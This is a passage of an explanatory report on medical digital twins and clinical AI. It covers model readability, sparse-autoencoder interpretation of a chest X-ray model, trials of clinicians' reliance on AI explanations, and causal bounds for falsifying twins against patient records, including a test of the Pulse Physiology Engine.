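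| What happened to the cancer | Twin predicted a complete response | Twin predicted an incomplete response |
|---|---|---|
| It disappeared completely (14 patients) | 10 | 4 |
| It did not (17 patients) | 4 | 13 |

The digital twins predicted the response correctly for 74% of patients, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 86%. Always guessing "incomplete response" would have been right for 17 patients, or 55%. The twins were right for ten patients this guess got wrong, but wrong for four it got right. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so the test does not firmly show that the twins do better.

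The twins seem to contain some information about who will respond. Assigning the 14 predictions of a complete response at random would get ten or more right only about 1% of the time. A review of learned models for the same cancer, *Artificial intelligence for predicting pathological complete response to neoadjuvant therapy*, notes that doctors still lack reliable tools for predicting an individual's response. Researchers would need to run a learned model on the same patients to find out whether the twins' readability reduced their accuracy.

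The team then looked for extra drugs for the 13 patients whose incomplete response the twins had predicted correctly. They switched off each gene in the network in turn and checked for cell death. According to Ralls, this produced at least one candidate for 12 patients. The network predicted a complete response for ten of them, eight with one added drug and two with a pair. The most common target was ATM, a protein that helps cells repair DNA. The team did not test the suggested drugs in these patients, so the estimates of how they would have responded are unverified.

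The search also left out the twins whose predictions had been wrong, but a doctor could not identify those before treatment. In a clinic, 17 twins would have predicted an incomplete response, including four for patients whose cancer later disappeared. A search could have suggested an extra drug, with its side effects, to people who did not need it.

### Where hybrid models become opaque

The tumour network contains only what researchers have already published, so it cannot propose an unknown mechanism. Sadée, Testa and colleagues (2025), in *Medical digital twins*, recommend combining mechanistic and learned models because their weaknesses differ. Learned models can make predictions about diseases that nobody fully understands, but they often become less accurate with new groups of patients. Mechanistic models stay more accurate with new groups, but their developers have to simplify complex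 diseases.

How readable a hybrid is depends on what the learned part passes to the equations. If a network measures a tumour's volume on a CT scan, a radiologist can measure the same tumour and compare. But Sadée and colleagues also describe networks that reduce scans, records or genetic tests to lists of abstract numbers, which developers join and feed into the twin. These numbers do not correspond directly to anything physical, so a doctor has nothing to compare them with.

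Even one learned number can determine the result. Suppose a digital twin models a tumour as growing at a constant rate r, so that its volume doubles every 0.69/r days, and a network estimates r from a scan. An estimate of 0.01 gives a doubling time of 69 days, while 0.02 gives about 35. A doctor can follow the equation without learning why the network produced one value rather than the other.

Sadée and colleagues also propose that doctors question the twin through a language model, which would run the simulation and report the findings. The report could contain errors even if the simulation was correct. Showing the twin's own figures next to the report would make such errors easier to spot.

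*Design for a digital twin in clinical patient care*, by Nitschke, Brandl and colleagues, proposes a twin that links many existing models. When several models estimate the same thing, another model combines their estimates. In the paper's prostate cancer example, one model can estimate the chance of high-grade cancer before an MRI scan, and three can afterwards. If the three gave 20%, 60% and 70%, a simple average would be 50%. Every result comes with a list of the models and patient data that influenced it, so a doctor could see that the scan had raised the estimate. But the design accepts any type of model, and the list would not show why the network that read the scan gave 70%.

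Nitschke and colleagues also compared ways of combining the answers, from readable weighted averages to neural networks, in an exploratory study of heart disease and brain tumours. They found no significant difference in performance. This fits Rudin's view, because the inputs at this stage are already meaningful numbers.

### Reading the inside of a trained network

Some researchers try to interpret an existing network. They can record the output of each unit, or neuron, for many patients and look for what makes it respond. The standard view has been that this reveals little about how the network works, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as pacemakers and the edge of the image.

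Sparse autoencoders are a way of separating such mixtures. An autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal numbers, h, as a longer list, a, and then rebuild the originals from it:

a = max(0, W h + c), ĥ = D a + d.

Training adjusts W, c, D and d to make

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

as small as possible, while preventing the autoencoder from avoiding the penalty by simply rescaling its numbers. The first term measures how badly the rebuilt numbers, ĥ, match the originals. The second penalises large values in the list, so that most entries are zero for any one patient. Researchers call each entry a feature. They look at the inputs that activate it most and give it a name, such as "pacemaker" if the top 50 X-rays all show one.

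A feature's name is only plausible until it is tested. Researchers can test it by strengthening the feature inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the name suggests. In 2025, Kenza Bouzid and colleagues at Microsoft named and tested features in MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They found features that seemed to stand for medical devices, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and changes since an earlier X-ray. When they altered features to steer the reports, the results were mixed. A doctor therefore could not assume that an active "pacemaker" feature was the reason a report mentioned a pacemaker.

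The list is also incomplete. The rebuilt numbers never match the originals exactly, and whatever the autoencoder misses may still affect the diagnosis. Retraining the autoencoder with a different λ or a longer list can produce different features from the same network.

Even a network with few mixed neurons would be hard to read. If 90% of the neurons in a network of a million each responded to one clear thing, engineers could read those without an autoencoder, but the other 100,000 would remain unclear. Knowing what each neuron responds to also does not explain how thousands of them combine to produce a diagnosis.

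### When a readable model is wrong about the patient

Eight of the 31 tumour twins gave the wrong prediction even though anyone could inspect their rules. The researchers built each twin from DNA alone, without data on which genes were active, and left out the immune cells and other tissue around the tumour. A doctor could check every link and find no mistake, because the problem may lie in what the model omits. A correct equation can also contain the wrong numbers for a patient, as with the two twins described earlier that matched the same blood pressure but favoured different treatments.

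A twin's results depend heavily on how the patient is described, as one tumour shows. It was the only one of the 13 for which the drug search found nothing. Ralls reports that a map of gene activity showed three groups of cancer cells in different parts of the tumour. When the researchers simulated each group separately, all three had targets that the twin of the whole tumour had missed, and the network predicted that one group would respond completely to an added drug. Nobody could have discovered by reading the twin's rules that it had treated three groups of cells as one. A sample taken after treatment contained a fourth, distinct group with two changes linked to resistance in the network.

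## Do explanations improve clinicians' trust and decisions?

An explanation is useful to clinicians if it makes them more likely to follow a system's advice when the advice is right and less likely when it is wrong. Many studies instead measure whether clinicians trust the system more, which is easier but does not show whether they have learned when to trust it.

Researchers have to show clinicians both right and wrong advice to tell whether explanations help them judge the advice or just make them trust it more. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a study that used only cases with correct advice, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The study therefore couldn't test whether extra trust leads clinicians to follow wrong advice.

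### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting correct advice. Researchers can count both errors by having clinicians answer on their own, see the advice and then give a final answer. In a hypothetical example, a doctor does this for 100 X-rays, seeing only the system's diagnosis in the first round and a heat map as well in the second.

| Doctor's first answer | System's advice | X-rays | Final answer right, no heat map | Final answer right, with heat map |
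|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 77 | 79 |

With the heat map, under-reliance falls from ten cases to four (second row), but over-reliance rises from three to seven (third row). Overall accuracy improves by two points, so the heat map would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy.

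Whether the heat map helps also depends on how good the system is. The heat map makes the doctor 30 percentage points more likely to accept a right correction and 40 points more likely to give up a right answer. The net effect is 20 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.4 = +2 correct diagnoses. At a hospital where the system performs worse, there might be ten X-rays in the second row and 20 in the third. The net effect would be 10 × 0.3 − 20 × 0.4 = −5, even though the doctor behaves the same way.

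### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states with both good and bad AI advice. Each clinician read descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. About half, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

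Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did about two points better than those who did not, but the difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval: 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Even a 7.2-point gain would have offset less than two thirds of the harm from the biased model.

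The heat maps didn't help the clinicians, even though they showed what was wrong with the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Engineers have used similar maps to discover that a network was relying on side markers on X-rays. But an engineer checking a network already suspects a fault and looks at many images, whereas these clinicians each saw a few patients and were trying to make a diagnosis.

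Wrong AI advice can greatly reduce clinicians' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product would mislead them.

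*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, on whether explanations reduce this kind of error. Neither heat maps nor heat maps with added numerical details made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty explanation method cannot account for the result.

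### Advice from language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which doctors may find easier to judge than a coloured map. The stated reasons may not be what produced the answer, but they could still help a doctor check it.

The first randomised trials tested access to a language model, not the effect of its explanations. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group, so the physicians with access to it could have scored higher than they did. Some may have rejected good advice, and others may not have given the model the information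 it needed.

Later trials were more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that physicians using GPT-4 did better on questions about managing patients but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI advice improved diagnosis whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. However, clinicians working with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone in either trial.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared types of explanation. The study randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The other three groups saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group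 with step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI and 7.2 points above the group given little or no explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their other results give this little support. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw the reasoning and 30.6% of the time if they saw only the diagnosis. Seeing the reasoning may have led radiologists to accept right answers without helping them reject wrong ones. The list of five diagnoses was the most misleading format, and radiologists followed its first entry in 80% of such cases. These percentages come from only a few patients, because GPT-4 was wrong about four of the 20 when it reasoned step by step.

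The groups also received advice of different quality. GPT-4 was right for 80% of patients when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list, counting only the first entry. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for these differences. But the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the patients for whom GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. They note that this also removes cases in which the advice could have made the most difference.

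*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied AI advice with citations. Citations let a doctor check an answer, though they don't explain how the model reached it. The researchers built an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering questions about skin disease. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After answering each one alone, they saw the assistant's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

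Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their responses to the advice differed sharply depending on whether they thought at least one source supported it.

| | At least one source seemed to support the advice | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, advice right: adopted the advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
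| Physician right, advice wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians reasonably gave weight to the sources. On questions that three physicians had rated, the assistant was right 93% of the time when most of the three found a supporting source, and 66% of the time when they did not. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians usually gave up their own correct answer.

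The experiment cannot show how much of this the citations caused, because no group saw the answers without sources. The physicians also judged the sources after reading the answer, and those who already found it convincing may have been quicker to see support for it. The researchers tried to prevent this by reminding the physicians each time to judge the sources separately from whether the answer was correct.

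Newer models have since overtaken those used in both experiments. A better model would give wrong advice less often, but the experiments do not show whether doctors would spot its remaining errors more or less easily. *AI Consilium* cites another study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

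*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language-model advice have used written cases or structured tasks. Clinicians may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real care that checked whether specialists were copying the chatbot's assessments. A classification program could barely distinguish the notes of specialists who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how the specialists would have responded to a persuasive mistake.

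### More trust and better decisions in medical imaging

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Of the 34 that measured decisions, 23 found that explanations improved them. Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by including cases that the system got wrong. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results, and one found no effect.

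The 23 positive results on decisions are weaker evidence for explanations than they seem, because some of the improvement came from the AI's predictions. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. Ud Din and colleagues count this study as positive, but the 0.8-point gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. When the heat maps led neurosurgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

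Many of the studies were also weak. About two thirds involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated 31 as having a high risk of bias. In one of the few studies with a low risk, 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer system. More detail did not affect their trust, but it made the explanations harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate.

More trust helps when clinicians are ignoring an accurate system. This may have been the problem in an emergency department during the COVID-19 pandemic, where 45 physicians received an accurate model's predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays but did not change their diagnoses. If clinicians already follow most of a system's advice, however, more trust mainly leads them to accept more of its errors. A hospital cannot tell from a trust rating which situation it is in.

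Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are not a reliable substitute for testing its effects. In a test of what several kinds of AI output meant, 27 ophthalmologists often understood less than they thought. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

The two studies with positive safety results used explanations that made clinicians compare possibilities. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other showed similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such designs work because clinicians have to weigh alternatives, whereas a heat map only requires them to look at it. This is plausible, but the studies had 10 and 16 participants, so larger trials are needed to confirm it.

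### Which explanations clinicians prefer

Brown and colleagues asked 39 nurses and physicians to judge the three kinds of explanation they had applied to their model of patient deterioration. For each of five invented patients based on real records, the participants saw an attribution (how much each input contributed), a counterfactual (what would have changed the prediction) and a rule, in random order. They rated each explanation from −2 to +2.

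| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "Increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Participants rated attributions highest on all three questions, but the differences were small. When they rated each type again at the end, the differences on these questions were no longer statistically significant. Attributions also most influenced which measurements participants considered important, although participants changed fewer than one of their five choices on average. Most participants wanted short explanations, and 18 of the 39 wanted to see more than one type together.

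Brown and colleagues recommend that hospitals show attributions first. The ratings are evidence that clinicians like this approach, but not that it improves care. The model correctly identified all five patients as high risk, so the participants had no false alarms to reject. They also made no treatment decisions.

Heart specialists had a similar preference. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 health professionals in Germany, 12 of them cardiologists, about a planned warning system for worsening heart failure. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP, an attribution method, first. They liked seeing at a glance which blood tests mattered. Many found the rule-based explanations too simple, and one said the rule only repeated what they already knew.

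The counterfactuals caused more serious problems. They appeared as three rows of altered test results, which six participants at first took for measurements over time. One cardiologist noticed that a sodium level in the table would be incompatible with life, and also worried that a colleague might see that higher haemoglobin lowered the predicted risk and wrongly give a blood transfusion. Other participants liked the table because it seemed to show which treatments would help. These participants, who were among the specialists the system was meant for, were confusing a counterfactual explanation with a counterfactual outcome.

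### When clinicians want an explanation

Some clinicians want explanations mainly when they disagree with the system. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, from physicians to social workers. The participants tried out a mock-up of a system that predicts whether a patient's treatment will stop controlling the virus. One said they would open the explanation if they disagreed with the system's high-risk rating, but probably not if they agreed with it. Participants in Haas and colleagues' interviews similarly wanted a simple chart by default, with more detail on request for predictions that seemed doubtful.

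This would save time and direct attention to cases where either the clinician or the system must be wrong. But it would not help when both are wrong in the same way, as in the last row of the X-ray example, because the clinician would have no reason to look at the explanation.

Clinicians can also trust a system too much because it agrees with them. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, watched five Danish psychologists use a system that suggests which online therapy suits a patient. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but added that both might be wrong. By the end, when the system occasionally disagreed with them, the psychologists paused to compare its reasons with their own but kept trusting it. Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may encourage confirmation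 bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

The same study shows how an explanation can help. One invented patient had low scores on all the usual questionnaires, and several psychologists were unsure what to recommend. The system suggested treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation pointed to an answer the psychologists had overlooked, in which the patient reported having one. They could use this explanation without understanding the model, because they could check the answer in the patient's record. The psychologists also valued seeing the evidence against each suggestion and a chart of the model's uncertainty.

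The HIV clinicians most wanted help deciding what to do. One said they could already judge the risk from the patient's viral load, and that "a risk needs an intervention". The clinicians also wanted the system to consider homelessness and lack of money and family support, which they saw as major reasons treatment fails.

Some hoped to use the explanation to decide which of these problems to tackle first. One clinician imagined a 67% risk of failure, with 15 points of it due to homelessness, and said that a social worker might then try to find the patient housing. That may well be the right thing to do, but, as with lactate in the sepsis example, attributing 15 points to homelessness does not mean that housing the patient would lower the risk by 15 points. To estimate how much it would help, researchers would need evidence about what happens to patients who receive help with housing.

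### Trust in digital twins

There is much less evidence about trust in digital twins. Sonego and Stead (2025), in *Decider, overruler, or trusted companion?*, interviewed four specialists and held two workshops with a total of six lay people. Two of the six lay people disagreed that they would trust computer models and simulations to make medical recommendations for them, and four were neutral. The neutral participants wanted a second opinion, and those who disagreed said they might change their minds as the technology improved. All six were open to having a digital twin, but four worried that others might use it against them or without their consent.

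Six people are too few to represent the public, and they gave opinions about the idea of a digital twin without using one. The specialists had more experience, but one said it is hard to know how much simulations influence clinicians' decisions. For example, a three-dimensional model of an organ gives doctors a new way to see it, but it is uncertain whether this leads to better decisions.

The experiments on X-rays and language models are only a partial guide to how clinicians will respond to digital twins. A doctor who watches a simulation of a patient's own heart may find it more convincing than a risk score, or may be more aware that it is only a model. Researchers could test this by adapting Jabbour and colleagues' method, giving clinicians recommendations from both a sound twin and a deliberately faulty one. They would need to know which recommendations were wrong, but they could not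 tell from patients' records when the twin compares two treatments and the patient received only one. Simulated patients would avoid this problem, because researchers can calculate their outcomes under either treatment.

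## Why can a digital twin not be verified by comparing it with what happened to patients?

A patient's later results can test a digital twin's prediction only for the treatment the patient received. Nobody observes what would have happened under the other treatment. Records from many patients do not show this by themselves, because patients who received different treatments may also have differed in other ways that affected their outcomes (confounding). Such records can still prove a twin wrong, and under some conditions randomised trials or well-understood physics allow a stronger conclusion.

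### One treatment course, recorded with gaps

*Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (Farzi, Kipps and colleagues, 2026) describes "double invisibility". The outcome under the treatment a patient did not receive is missing, and the record of the treatment they did receive is often incomplete. Patients miss appointments, skip doses, switch drugs or drop out of a study. If those who drop out are mostly the ones who felt worse, a twin that is too optimistic may match the remaining records well.

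Gaps in hospital records are also not random, because staff decide whom to test partly by how ill a patient seems. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn et al., 2026) cites research in which, for most common laboratory tests, whether and when the test was ordered helped to predict three-year survival, whatever the result. Analysts often fill an empty lactate field with a code such as −1, and a model can learn from that code that no doctor ordered the test. A twin trained on such records may therefore predict well without learning how the body responds to treatment.

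Comparing several hospitals is of limited help, because their death rates can differ even when the disease works identically in each. Suppose that patients at two hospitals do not differ in the data a model uses, but that 20% are severely ill at the first hospital and 40% at the second. If half of severely ill patients die and a tenth of the others do, the death rates are 18% and 26%. Shahin and colleagues construct a similar case with a gap of 9.6 percentage points. They also prove that matching results at different hospitals do not establish that the biology is the same. One way to find out whether it is the same is to give every patient at every hospital the same test, provided that the test captures everything about the patient's condition that affects the outcome.

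### Average effects and the effect in one patient

Whether anyone can check a digital twin's comparison of two treatments depends on which effect it estimates. Let Y(1) be a patient's outcome with a treatment and Y(0) the same patient's outcome without it.

| Effect | What it measures | Can a randomised trial establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)] | The average difference across a population | Yes, for people like the participants |
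| Conditional average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0) given X = x] | The average difference among patients with characteristics x | Yes, if enough participants have them |
| Individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0) for one person | The difference in this very patient | No, unless researchers add assumptions that they cannot test |

Farzi and colleagues give the example of a twin for studying whether a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, affects the risk of dementia. The average effect is the difference in five-year dementia risk between giving everyone the statin and giving everyone the alternative. The conditional average effect is the same difference among people who share a particular patient's age and medical history. The individual effect is whether taking the statin instead of the alternative would change whether that patient develops dementia.

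A trial can estimate the first of these because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, apart from the treatment. The estimate applies to the kind of people who took part. *Causal inference and digital twins* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Peck and colleagues, 2026) reports that trials typically exclude more than 75% of patients. As many as 30% of participants leave before the end. Conditional averages need more data, because a trial of 2,000 people might include only 20 women over 80 with kidney disease.

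Even a perfect trial can't establish how a drug affects each patient. Suppose that 60% of patients recover with a drug and 50% recover without it. The drug may help 10% of patients and harm nobody. Or it may help 50% and harm 40%, with the remaining 10% recovering either way. Both would produce the same trial results, but a patient would feel very differently about taking the drug in the second case.

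A twin can still show an individual effect, because a computer can run the same virtual patient twice. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) explains that the result depends on how the program links the two runs. For example, a program might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and have the virtual patient recover if the number is below 0.6 with the drug or below 0.5 without it. If both runs use the same number, the drug helps 10% of virtual patients and harms none. If each run draws its own number, the drug helps 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% and harms 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Both programs match the trial's recovery rates exactly, so the trial cannot show which one describes real patients.

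Developers can avoid claiming too much by describing a twin's outputs as possible outcomes. *CaMeWM* (2026), for example, describes its generated scans of a tumour under different treatments as samples of what could happen, not as the scans the patient would actually have had. A patient with a stable condition can sometimes try two treatments one after the other, but comparing the results assumes that the patient has not changed between the two periods.

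Doctors can usually manage without knowing the individual effect because, as Farzi and colleagues note, they generally choose treatments based on conditional averages. A twin that estimated these averages reliably would be very useful, but if it displayed "this drug will lower your risk by 10 points," no one could verify that claim for the individual patient.

### A definition of a correct twin

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, propose a standard based on what would happen to groups of similar patients. They call a twin interventionally correct if, for practically every starting condition x₀ and every sequence of treatments a,

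distribution of X̂(x₀, a) = distribution of X(a) given X₀ = x₀.

X̂(x₀, a) is the course the twin simulates from starting condition x₀ under treatments a. X(a) is the course a real patient would follow if given treatments a, whatever the doctor actually chose. Suppose 30% of patients who start with a certain blood pressure would still have low pressure after two hours of fluids. A correct twin, run many times from the same start, would show low pressure in 30% of its runs.

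The standard is demanding because it covers treatments that such patients seldom or never receive. But it does not require a twin to predict what will happen to any one patient, just as someone who knows that a die is fair still cannot predict the next roll. Cornish and colleagues consider correctness in this sense the strongest guarantee available when chance affects the outcome, and it is enough for choosing the treatment with the best range of likely results.

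### Why more records cannot certify a twin

Suppose that doctors gave a drug to 70% of a group of patients with low blood pressure, and that the treated patients' pressure averaged 80 an hour later. A twin predicts that the average would have been 80 if the whole group had received the drug. That prediction is correct only if the untreated 30% would also have averaged 80 on the drug.

If the untreated patients would also have averaged 80 on the drug, the twin is correct. If they would have averaged only 60, the true average for the whole group on the drug is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74, and the twin is wrong. The records are identical in both cases because they contain no outcomes on the drug for people who did not take it. Adding a million patients would make the estimates of the 70% and the 80 more precise, but it would not show which case is true.

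Cornish and colleagues prove that whenever some patients received a different sequence of treatments from the one the twin simulates, more than one distribution of outcomes under that sequence fits the records. Without further assumptions, researchers therefore cannot certify a twin as interventionally correct, even with infinitely many records. The result is standard in statistics, but Cornish and colleagues think it is less widely known among people who work on digital twins.

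The untreated 30% may well differ from the rest because of confounding. Cornish and colleagues illustrate this with a digital twin of a car. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes one with old pads skid. Drivers know how old their pads are and avoid braking hard on old ones, but the dataset does not include the pads' age, so hard braking appears to work well in the data. A twin that represents only cars with new pads matches the data closely, while one that correctly represents the whole fleet does not, so choosing between them by comparing their outputs with the data would select the wrong twin.

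Doctors also act on information that isn't in the patient's record, such as how the patient looks or what a relative has told them. Researchers often assume that there is no unmeasured confounding. In medicine, this means that the data capture all the information clinicians use to decide on treatment (Taufiq, 2024, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*). Recording more of that information makes the assumption more plausible, but researchers can rarely be sure that it holds.

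### How records can refute a twin

Comparing a twin with patient records can disprove it but not confirm it. Cornish and colleagues look for a statement that must be true if the twin is correct, then check whether the records contradict it. Their method builds on bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990, which hold even under the worst possible confounding.

Let p be the share of the group that received the treatment, m their average outcome, and L and U the lowest and highest possible outcomes. The average if everyone had received the treatment must then lie between

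p × m + (1 − p) × L and p × m + (1 − p) × U.

In the example, suppose blood pressure can only be between 50 and 100. If every untreated patient would have had a pressure of 50 on the drug, the average for the whole group on the drug would have been 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71. If every untreated patient would have had a pressure of 100, it would have been 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 100 = 86. The true average is therefore between 71 and 86, whatever the doctors knew when they chose whom to treat.

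A twin that predicts an average of 90 is therefore wrong. A twin that predicts 75 may be right, but the records can't confirm it because the true figure could also be 85. Narrowing the range requires further assumptions, since every value in it is consistent with the records.

Real blood pressures can fall outside 50 to 100. Researchers can count any reading below 50 as 50 and any above 100 as 100, for both the patients and the twin, but the test then applies to the averages of these capped readings. They also have to allow for chance, so they reject a prediction only if the twin's whole margin of error lies beyond the margin of error for the bound.

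The method works best when most patients received the treatment, because the width of the range is (1 − p) × (U − L), which is 15 in the example. If only 10% of the group had received the drug, the range would run from 53 to 98 and rule out almost nothing.

This is a serious problem for twins that simulate treatment over several hours, because few patients receive exactly the same sequence of treatments. Cornish and colleagues' main mathematical contribution is a version of the bounds that accounts for patients' condition during treatment. Suppose a twin simulates giving fluids in the first hour and a vasopressor in the second. Out of 100 patients, 90 get fluids in the first hour, and 30 of those 90 still have low blood pressure at the end of it. Doctors then give the vasopressor to 27 of those 30 and to three of the other 60.

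Only 30 of the 100 patients followed the whole sequence, so Manski's range covers 70% of the distance between the lowest and highest outcomes. The new bounds can be limited to patients whose pressure would still be low after an hour of fluids. This group includes the 30 patients above and possibly some of the ten who did not get fluids. Nobody knows which of the ten belong, so the method includes them all. Of these 40 patients, 27 followed the sequence, so the range shrinks to 32.5% of the distance.

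### The test of the Pulse Physiology Engine

Cornish and colleagues tried their method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body used in medical education, training and research. They compared the simulator with the records of 11,677 patients with sepsis in intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. For each patient, they used hourly data from the first four hours and sorted the doses of fluids and vasopressors into 25 combinations.

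The researchers used 583 of the patients to choose the hypotheses and the other 11,094 to test them. There were 1,442 hypotheses about 14 quantities, such as sodium in the blood. Each concerned one quantity in patients of a certain sex and age group who had certain earlier readings and received a certain sequence of doses. The hypothesis was either that Pulse's average was no lower than the lower bound or that it was no higher than the upper bound. The researchers ran 26,115 simulations and set the threshold for rejection so that the chance of even one false rejection was at most 5%.

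They rejected 85 hypotheses, or about 6%.

| Quantity | Hypotheses tested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 94 | 24 |
| Sodium in the blood | 94 | 21 |
| Potassium in the blood | 94 | 13 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 |
| Calcium in the blood | 88 | 5 |
| Glucose in the blood | 96 | 5 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in the arteries | 70 | 3 |
| Bicarbonate in the blood | 90 | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 |

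Manski's original bounds led to the rejection of only 22 of 690 hypotheses, but one of these concerned a tenth quantity, the oxygen pressure in the arteries. Using approximations to calculate the margins of error, which is less cautious, raised the number of rejections with the new bounds from 85 to 281.

The errors had a consistent direction, with Pulse's averages too low for chloride and skin temperature and too high for sodium and glucose. A developer would know from this where to start looking for the fault, and a doctor would know which outputs to distrust.

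One likely cause is that the researchers' version of Pulse let them enter only a patient's age, sex, weight, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure, and started everything else at default values. Of the 85 rejections, 83 concerned quantities that started at a default. A virtual patient who starts with a standard sodium level may still differ greatly from a real patient with sepsis four hours later.

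The researchers rejected none of the 162 hypotheses about heart rate, but this does not show that Pulse simulates heart rate correctly, because its predictions could be wrong by less than the bounds can detect.

### How a direct comparison can mislead

A simpler test would be to compare the twin's average with the average of the patients who received the same treatment. Cornish and colleagues did this for bicarbonate in two groups of patients with different treatment sequences. Pulse's averages were close to the patients' averages in the first group and further from them in the second, so this comparison would suggest that Pulse was more accurate for the first group. However, its prediction for that group was above the upper bound after one hour and therefore wrong, while the bounds did not refute any of its predictions for the second group.

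In the invented example below, the treated patients in both groups have an average blood pressure of 80, and possible values again run from 50 to 100.

| | Share treated | Range for the true average | Twin's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 95% | 78.5 to 81 | 83 | Refuted |
| Group 2 | 40% | 62 to 92 | 90 | Not refuted |

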